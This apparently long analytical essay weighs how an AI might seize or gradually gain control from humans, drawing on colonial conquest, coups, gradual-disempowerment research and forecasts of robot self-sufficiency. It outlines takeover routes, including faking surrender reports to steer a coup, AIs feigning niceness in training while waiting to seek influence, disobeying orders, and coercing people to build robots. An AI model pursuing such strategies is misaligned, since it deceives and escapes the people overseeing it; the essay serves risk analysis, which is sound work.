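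In 1764, at Buxar, around 7,000 East India Company troops defeated nearly 40,000 enemy soldiers, according to the National Army Museum. The Mughal emperor then appointed the Company to govern Bengal, which greatly increased its income. Trade and land taxes paid for the Company's soldiers, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The Armies of the East India Company*, and these soldiers could then conquer more land to tax. Some Indian rulers also agreed to pay for Company troops as part of an alliance. The ruler of Oudh paid for the largest army of all, according to an article from the South African Military History Society.

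In 1834–35, the Bengal army, the largest of the East India Company's three, had about 15,000 Europeans and 100,000 sepoys (Indian soldiers in British service), according to Peers's *Between Mars and Mammon* (1995). India had roughly 200 million people at the time, though many of them lived under Indian princes.

Historians disagree about why the East India Company won. The National Army Museum credits European training and weapons, but Peers cites several studies that found the British had no clear technological advantage until the mid-nineteenth century, after most of the major conquests. *Rethinking the origins of British India* (Roy 2013) emphasises taxable resources and the strategies of the Company's rivals. That suggests money for soldiers mattered at least as much as better guns. A wealthy AI could pay people too, but the Company could also collect taxes by force, which made its income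 much harder to cut off.

Relying on local soldiers was also the Company's greatest weakness. In 1844 the governor-general, Henry Hardinge, wrote that "our power rests exclusively on the fidelity of this native army". The British kept their three armies separate, partly so that they could use one against another. In 1857 most of the sepoy regiments in the Bengal army mutinied, but those in the other two armies did not. The British put down the revolt with great bloodshed, and their government took over running India from the Company. A commission then proposed an army of 190,000 sepoys and 80,000 Europeans, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates. Europeans would have made up 30% of it, compared with 13% of the Bengal army two decades earlier.

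An AI that ruled through human soldiers would face the same danger of mutiny. It might divide them as the British did, but until it had robots, it would have no troops of its own to use if they rebelled.

### Coups

Coups are usually much faster than conquests because the plotters try to take over a state's army and offices instead of destroying them. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*.

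In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He thinks a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else will do. An officer who joins the losing side may go to prison, and if the army splits evenly there may be a civil war. Most officers therefore want to be on the same side as the others, whichever side that is. This differs from the usual explanation, which Sutton (2016) describes in a book review, that military leaders overthrow governments because they have the guns.

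Plotters can win such a game by making their victory look inevitable. An officer who has been privately persuaded that the coup will succeed may still hesitate if he thinks his colleagues expect it to fail. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* says Singh builds on the idea of common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A public broadcast can create common knowledge where a hundred secret messages may not.

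Singh found a strong correlation between plotters appearing to be in control and their coups succeeding. But it's easier to appear in control when you are already winning, so the correlation probably exaggerates how much appearances matter. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* also points to a coup in Singh's book in which loyalty mattered more than messaging. That coup collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

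Of these precedents, coups provide the best evidence that a group can seize power without mass violence. In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that just under half involved any deaths. Coups led by senior officers were less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. Results can vary a lot even within one country. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, then another in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

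An AI that advised generals or ran a country's military communications might be able to make a takeover look inevitable, perhaps by faking reports that other units had already surrendered. But Lawfare cautions that countries where bloodless coups are normal differ greatly from those where a coup is a complete break with legitimacy, as when Augusto Pinochet overthrew Salvador Allende in Chile. A coup by a machine would surely be such a break. It would also win only one country, and foreign governments would have time to react.

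Governments can make coups harder by keeping several armed forces that don't answer to one another, such as a presidential guard and a militarised police. De Bruin (2020), in *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, found that this makes coups less likely to succeed, although resentment in the regular army can provoke new attempts. Trustworthy AIs that watched for rogue ones could make an AI takeover harder in a similar way.

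### How an AI would differ from a conqueror

An AI would have some advantages that Cortés lacked. It could copy itself, whereas Cortés depended on reinforcements, and one of his main sources of them was a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. The copies might also cooperate better than the conquistadors, who conquered Peru despite fighting a civil war among themselves. And an AI could start out knowing a great deal about the people it hoped to control, while Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he arrived.

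An AI would also start in a much weaker position than the conquistadors in other ways. Cortés and Pizarro seized emperors in person, which an AI without a body could not do. The Aztecs couldn't read Cortés's plans, test how he would behave if he thought he was winning, or change his goals. An AI company can attempt all three with its own systems, though none of its methods is reliable. Cortés also came from a country beyond the Aztecs' reach, and Kokotajlo accepts that claiming to represent a powerful state may have been crucial to getting an audience. An AI would instead start on computers owned by the people it wanted to overpower.

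The conquistadors also benefited from surprise. The Incas let Pizarro approach because they misjudged what he would dare to do, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. Kokotajlo notes that no AI would have experience taking over a world, and can only suggest that greater intelligence might make up for this.

The precedents fit best if an AI helps one human faction against another, as in Kokotajlo's scenario of a war between people with AI advisers. Cortés's allies and the bankers of Bengal wanted their rulers gone for their own reasons, and many of them did not see how much power they were giving the newcomers. An AI could exploit a similar mistake if people disliked their human rivals more than they feared the AI. A united humanity would be much harder to defeat this way.

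### Can history give us odds?

Kokotajlo's cases show that small groups sometimes win, but not how often, because he chose examples in which they did. In the 2023 study *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate odds from history using reference classes, which are groups of past events similar enough to suggest how likely a new event is. He used six classes, which did not include conquests or coups: newly intelligent species, other threats of extinction, governments and corporations, past inventions, existing AI systems, and defective products.

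Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined the classes, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. His estimates of the share of human resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He was surprised that something like a takeover looked so much more likely than extinction.

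These numbers depend heavily on which comparisons he chose. For example, about half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans reached their part of the world. If humans are the right comparison for superintelligent AI, that suggests a 50% chance of extinction. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight reduces the figure to about 6%, and averaging over 450 species of primate reduces it to 0.1%. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that it is still useful to know which comparison a high estimate depends on, and the megafauna comparison was the only one that gave a chance of extinction in the middle or high double digits.

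The megafauna extinctions also suggest that the speed of arrival matters. Humans seem to have wiped out 62 to 80% of these species in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A superintelligence might likewise be more dangerous if it appeared suddenly than if people had years to adapt to it.

The takeover figures are harder to interpret. They are estimates of the expected share of resources under AI control, not of the probability of a takeover, and Freitas-Groff based some of them on forecasts of how much work machines could do. A company could give most of its work to AI and still be able to switch it off. Freitas-Groff calls the study a rough, non-academic exercise and recommends it only as a starting point. Using it that way seems reasonable for extinction, although the range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, is so wide that it rules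 out few opinions. The takeover figures are a better guide to how much of the economy AI might run than to whether people could take it back.

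## Could control pass to AI without anyone seizing it?

People could lose control to AI by giving it away. Companies, governments and individuals might let AI make one decision after another because it does so faster or more cheaply, and later find they can't take back control. This would not require a robot army or a rebellion, and perhaps not even an AI that sought power.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described such a future in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that rejects the usual picture of a malicious AI catching its creators by surprise. Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force can try many ways of reducing the number of reported crimes and keep the ones that work. Learning how to prevent crime is harder, because nobody can count the crimes that go unreported. In Christiano's account, AI would widen the gap between reducing reports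 and preventing crime by trying far more strategies, and the police might end up lowering the count by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Similarly, investors would "own" shares in more and more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world.

For a while, people would notice such failures and correct them. But as the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI would again pursue something easy to measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer.

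In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said this would be hard to undo. Once people had delegated their work to, say, 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the workers would be powerful enough to stop them from changing course.

This route takes time. Christiano expected it only if AI spread widely through the economy before becoming overwhelmingly powerful. If AI progressed fast enough, he expected something closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover, beginning inside a single laboratory.

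### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a general argument about the economy, the state and culture. People steer all three on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

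In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Companies sell coffee because people want it and can afford it, and most people can afford it because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work instead, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would tend to lose business to companies that didn't. The warning might also come late, because in the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

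Culture depends on people too, because ideas have always needed people to spread them. Communities that adopted very destructive ideas tended to fail, and the ideas usually disappeared with them. AI systems that write, recommend and pass on ideas could keep a harmful ideology going even if it ruined its human followers. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people get from culture the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it says social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. Researchers still dispute how large those effects were, so this is weak support for putting culture first.

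### A state that no longer needs its citizens

A democracy that gets most of its money by taxing wages needs people to be healthy, educated and employed, or it would go broke. If companies replaced most of their workers with AI and the government taxed AI profits instead, schools would no longer increase its revenue. A general strike, which would once have brought down the government in a week, would stop almost nothing.

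The government then automates its police and army. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may stage a coup if the government mistreats their families. Automated forces would remove both risks, and AI surveillance could help break up protests before they grew. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

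The citizens might vote for a generous basic income while they still had influence. This would solve their money problem, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it would also make them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. If a later government cut the payments, they would have little to bargain with. A president who wanted to reverse the shift to AI would need officials who could run the tax office without it, and might not find any. Rival countries that kept their AI would also pull ahead.

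The nearest real examples are rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people. Kulveit and colleagues say that such states can become less responsive to their citizens and buy the loyalty of elites and the army. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, but says that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia, where oil money pays for extensive public services. Saudi Arabia is better evidence that a state can keep its citizens comfortable while giving them very little say.

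Norway is a partial counterexample. It has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state gets a large income from something other than its people. No state has ever stopped needing its people entirely, so we don't know whether good institutions would survive that.

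### How far delegation has gone

AI companies are delegating a lot of their own work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. By September, its model Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

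Claude also seems to be getting better at research decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

Other evidence suggests that AI is still far from running research by itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, even though Claude was writing a large majority of its code. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether leading models could invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of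 dollars' worth of computing.

Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI research had not significantly accelerated overall and that humans remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, saw recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. A formal assessment deserves more weight than an interview remark, but AI development is changing quickly enough that the October finding may not hold for long.

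These figures all measure how much work AI does, not how much authority it has. An engineer who checks Claude's code and can reject it is still in charge, even if she writes none herself. But she has a reason to check less, because human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. If review takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project can go only five times faster. To go faster still, the company has to speed up the review, hand it to AI or skip some of it. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of pressure, though the bottleneck doesn't show that Anthropic has given in to it.

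Something similar could happen to people who never decide to hand over their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people value even while a person still signs off on it.

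People can depend on AI without losing control to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have no realistic way of getting their influence back. By that test, AI companies have not lost control. They could go back to writing their own code, although this would be slow and expensive and would give their competitors an advantage.

### Could people keep control?

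The people who own AI might keep control of it. Shares, taxes and public payments could make people rich even if nobody wanted to hire them. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but they expect people's share of influence to shrink anyway. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

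That comparison is imperfect because the entrepreneurs owned their factories, whereas an AI's work legally belongs to somebody else. Those owners would have to lose control in another way, for example by no longer understanding what their companies were doing. They would also need courts and police to enforce their property rights, so ownership would protect them only as long as the state still answered to people. It would do little to protect most people, who don't own much.

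Another hope is that trustworthy AIs would warn people and represent their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates, which could argue for people's interests while keeping up with other AIs. But they don't think it is enough for each AI to do what its user wants. AIs could faithfully follow instructions to raise a company's profits or strengthen a government's army while people as a whole lost influence.

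But superintelligent advisers who cared about their users would probably mention this. They could also help companies and governments reach agreements too complicated for humans to negotiate or enforce. So this objection seems strong if the AIs are trustworthy and people ask them about the long term as well as the next quarter's profits, but much weaker if nobody can check whether the advice is honest.

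Governments could also regulate the competition by requiring human approval for critical decisions, limiting what AIs may own, or taxing AI profits to pay for human participation. *Position* recommends passing a tax early, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues regard most such limits as stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

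Military rivalry makes this worse. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. But several countries have given assurances that they won't hand such decisions to AI, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They recommend that the United States seek cooperation on safety, which would reduce the pressure to delegate.

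Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in stories of gradual disempowerment, each loss of influence leads to the next and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, form movements against them and sometimes change direction, which is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. However, Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they worry that strikes and protests would stop working. Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing early on, while people can still exert pressure by withholding their work or cooperation.

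### Drift or design?

Such a handover could happen whether or not any AI wanted it. In the first half of Christiano's essay and in most of *Gradual Disempowerment*, no AI needs to plan it. People approve each step because it benefits them, though they would never have approved the final result.

The second half of Christiano's essay considers AIs that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, and an AI that wanted influence would have a good reason to perform well, so training might fail to weed it out. It would then wait for an opportunity, as Karnofsky worried an AI might. If people gave more responsibility to the AIs that seemed nicest, they would also be rewarding skill at appearing nice.

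These two processes could look the same from outside for years. The difference would matter most when people tried to take back control. An AI with no wish for power might obey an order to hand back control, but people would still have to find others able to do the work and persuade rivals to take back control too. A misaligned AI that had been steering the process would have a reason to disobey. Better alignment would therefore help a great deal against deliberate steering, but might not stop a drift caused by competition between people.

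### Could it still end in violence?

Christiano describes both a violent and a bloodless ending. In the violent one, a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, which makes others fail too. Influence-seeking AIs then stop cooperating, because they have more to gain from controlling what is left than from behaving well. In the bloodless one, military leaders give an order and the machines don't carry it out. The leaders panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same machines.

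People might also fight one another. Christiano expects many humans to sympathise with the AI systems, and anyone whose income depended on the systems would have a reason to defend them. A government could use automated police against citizens who wanted to shut the systems down, even if no AI had chosen a side.

People could also die without a battle. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI-run industries might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people could no longer afford necessities. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or a combination of them. This is a personal estimate, with no calculation given in the quoted passage.

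Jedlička thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict. People who expect to lose their bargaining power have a reason to use it while the economy still needs workers and the army still needs soldiers. The worst violence might therefore come while people still had a chance of stopping the handover to AI.

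## How long would an AI need living people to keep its machines running?

An AI that controlled every government would still need people to keep its machines running. People now run the power stations, replace failed parts in the data centres, mine the raw materials for chips and operate the factories that make them. If everyone died before machines could do this work, the power would fail and the AI would stop running.

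Robots may therefore matter more after a takeover than during one. An AI could use people to gain control, but it would still need them until it had machines to replace them.

The argument doesn't apply to every possible AI. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running, but an AI whose only goal was to end human life might accept its own end too. An AI could also misjudge how much it depended on people, though a universal superintelligence would be less likely to make that mistake.

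### What an AI would have to do for itself

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a completely self-sufficient AI population. Such a population consists of AI systems and the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them. It is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

The AIs would need robots to maintain the power grid, the buildings and the chips just to stay switched on. They might at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware, but eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with their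 own pollution and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

An AI that knew how to run a power station would still need people if nobody had built robots to do the physical work. Cotra guesses that AI companies and their suppliers would automate such work within a couple of years of AI becoming capable enough, because they would want to do so as soon as they could. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

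Cotra also points out that AIs could take over the world and keep control while still needing people for important physical tasks. They could then manipulate or force people into building whatever the AIs lacked. Human workers would be safe from extermination for as long as the AIs needed them, but their work might include building the machines that would replace them.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra defended her forecast against Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in the magazine Asterisk. Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it would never happen.

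Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread much more slowly than software. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles per hour. They worked well and seemed useful, so he expected to see such robots everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects that making them reliable took more engineering, that people still had to maintain them and that the profits were small.

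Cotra expects AI to change how quickly such problems get solved. In a later essay in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes three thresholds for automating any sector. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything at all without people. It reaches parity when removing the machines would slow the work down more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed it up. Farming has not even reached adequacy. Tractors have greatly increased harvests, but without farmers they would sit idle and everyone would starve.

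In the same essay, Cotra guesses that AI research will reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could probably learn mining or electrical engineering from far less data than today's systems need. They would then mainly need enough machines to operate. To be barely self-sufficient, AIs would need only adequacy in producing AI, even if they worked far more slowly than people do now.

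Cotra's forecast depends heavily on AI research speeding up first. Lee could accept that AI will become brilliant at research and still expect decades of work on motors, joints and supply chains. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary intelligence within ten years but lacked the robot bodies.

### Brains or hands?

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks this is mostly because the AI controlling them is bad. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful without changing their bodies.

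Lee thinks robot bodies are also a long way behind. The human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. A robot can dance, because dancing is mostly a matter of physics, but picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, summarised a related argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He says engineers have no sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars make up for imperfect cameras with radar and lasers.

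Recent results favour Cotra's view. The designer of a set of difficult robot tasks says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had expected robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter. The company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both using only cameras. Its staff steered a robot through each task hundreds of times and trained a model on the recordings.

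General-purpose language models have also become surprisingly good at controlling robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that GPT-6 Astra could specify the exact positions of a robot's gripper, which had usually required a specialised model. But GPT-6 Astra had to stop for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which is far too slow for most work. Two months later, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% of attempts at 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which AI had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts.

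Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), an analysis of several robot tests, found a similar jump. On five long-running tests, the share of tasks that the best system could do reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five, went from 25% to 43% within three months. Over the whole year before that, it had grown only from 17% to 25%. Performance on precision tasks didn't measurably improve during that year, but then improved sharply. Robot hands can't have improved that much in three months, so most of the gain probably came from better AI controlling the robots.

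Still, Lee has a point about hands. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives results for a humanoid with five-fingered hands. It removed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%, and it succeeded with a ziplock bag in 40%. Robot arms with simple grippers scored between 74% and 90%. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different, but Google DeepMind itself considers work with several fingers a challenge.

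An AI might not need robots with human-like hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. But someone would have to redesign and rebuild those machines, which would be easier while people were still around.

### What robots could do in late 2026

The best AI models are better at walking a humanoid robot across a room than at using it to load a dishwasher. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, the model got five practice attempts and could save notes and code. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and other details.

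GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. But in 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Many of the tasks in maintaining a power station are more like loading laundry than using an abacus, because they involve awkward objects in awkward places.

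Robots have done better in factories, where the work is more predictable. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model called Gemini Robotics 2.5 and tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a success rate of 96%, but says the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving.

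The model is also much better than its predecessor at some less repetitive jobs. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), its success rate rose from zero to 93% at closing a toolbox lid and from zero to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

Even at a 96% success rate, a thousand attempts a day would leave forty failures for somebody to deal with. A factory can employ a person to do that, but a self-sufficient AI would need a robot that could notice each failure and fix it.

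### How many robots, and how soon?

Nobody has an exact count of the humanoid robots in production. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates for the first half of 2026 that range from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a figure of over 40,000 from the head of a Chinese industry body.

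Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts about 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year and predicts more than 50,000 for the whole year. Over 60% of the robots went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) instead puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, perhaps because it counts some entertainment as commercial. Lee said rapid growth in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong. The growth is rapid, but robots used for entertainment are much weaker evidence against his view than robots that do useful work.

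Suppose that factories make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, and that an AI needs 100 million a year. Production would have to grow 2,000-fold, which is about 11 doublings (2^11 = 2,048).

| Output doubles every | Time for 11 doublings | Output reaches 100 million a year in about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 5½ years | 2032 |
| 1 year | 11 years | 2037 |
| 3 years | 33 years | 2059 |

The answer depends far more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the highest count is right and factories make 80,000 humanoids this year, the higher starting point saves less than one doubling.

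In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière found that humanoid robot production doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. They don't trust this trend, because it started from a few hundred robots and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. Across five kinds of robot, including drones and robot vacuum cleaners, output doubled about every three years.

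A rush to build useful robots could be much faster than that. Denain and Rivière looked at wartime production for comparison. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold each year during the Second World War, up from 1.25-fold before. But building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing took the United States four years, even with enormous government spending.

Denain and Rivière also looked for physical bottlenecks. A factory the size of a car plant takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by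 the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Production was put at 50,000 in 2026, so it would have to double roughly every six to ten months to reach those levels.

These estimates assume that people run the scale-up. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with around 40,000 workers to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. An AI would therefore depend on people most directly during the scale-up, before it had enough robots to replace them.

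Eventually, robots could help build more robots, and growth might keep accelerating. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the first of the 11 doublings took a year and the growth rate doubled after every five, the first five would take five years, the next five would take two and a half, and the last would take three months, for a total of about eight years. If the growth rate instead doubled after each one, all 11 would take less than two years, but the last would have to happen in under nine hours.

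No factory could keep up with that, so physical limits would slow growth well before the end. One reader of the essay argued that a solar-powered factory would need so much energy that its shortest possible doubling time is longer than the essay estimates. Another thought that a superintelligence would cut costs faster than human engineers do as production grew. Both could be right, since a superintelligence might learn faster and still be limited by how quickly its factories could collect solar energy.

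Even if production doubles only every three years, as in the slow row of the table, output reaches 100 million long before Lee's median date, so slow production can't be his only reason for doubt. He thinks the doubling hasn't really started, because today's humanoids aren't good enough to be worth multiplying. Once someone has a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or a billion affordable copies.

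### Robots that break

Lee regards repair as a separate problem from production. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need fixing after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. If a robot's elbow motor wears out every week, no business will want the robot, however cheap it is to make.

A short working life would also undo much of the benefit of mass production. If each robot lasted only a week, factories making 100 million a year would keep only about 2 million working. Robots could repair one another, but this helps only if they spend much less time on repairs than on other work. The simulated robot in Artificial Analysis's test never wears out, so the test can't help settle this question.

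Durability also matters to the economic case for rapid growth. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour. That would be a strong incentive to build more robots. But a robot that broke beyond repair after one week would have saved only about $5,000.

Companies may not try very hard to solve this. Lee expects them to find it cheaper to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest. For example, someone can carry a box of parts to a robot bolted to the factory floor, so the robot doesn't need legs. That arrangement could suit a company for decades, but an AI without people would have no one to do the remaining work, and that could stop the whole factory.

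This seems to be Lee's best argument, because it doesn't require robots to stop improving. Businesses might automate most of the work and still leave people with a small, essential part. An AI that wanted to be independent would then have to pay to automate the last few per cent itself, or persuade its owners to do so even though that made no commercial sense.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

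Chip factories are very complicated, and much of what their workers know is not in any manual. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again.

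Cotra has two answers. Companies could train AIs on this knowledge while the workers were still there, because automating their work would be profitable. Or AIs could become good enough at learning that they would read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was not sure that automation would be so profitable, since saving a few thousand salaries would not make the machines run faster. Cotra replied that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was already struggling to meet demand from AI companies. If a shortage of experts limits how many factories it can open, an AI with their expertise would be very valuable. Collier asked about the thousands of less glamorous suppliers, which have weaker incentives to automate. Cotra expects robots that can do almost any task to do those suppliers' work, much as AI companies automated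 coding, conversation and essay writing together by training on a broad range of text.

The vanishing workers make a good test of self-sufficiency, but an AI that had already taken over would be in a better position because it could keep the experts at work, record everything they did and question them for years. Their unwritten knowledge would be a reason to keep them alive for longer, and losing it would be a much bigger obstacle for an AI that killed everyone quickly.

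### A route without robots

An AI might become self-sufficient without humanoids or chip factories. Cotra suggests that a superintelligence could direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay, she imagines AIs eventually running inside microscopic, bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

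If that worked, the calculations about gears and car factories would hardly matter. Machines that doubled in number every few hours could spread across the world in weeks, and they would need no miners or electricians. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. She and Lee disagree partly about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any human could discover radically new technology.

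Lee doesn't rule it out either. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build an artificial bird that uses as little energy as a real one and can land on a branch. Likewise, matching a body that heals itself might require a completely different kind of technology, and developing it could take decades, even with very intelligent AI.

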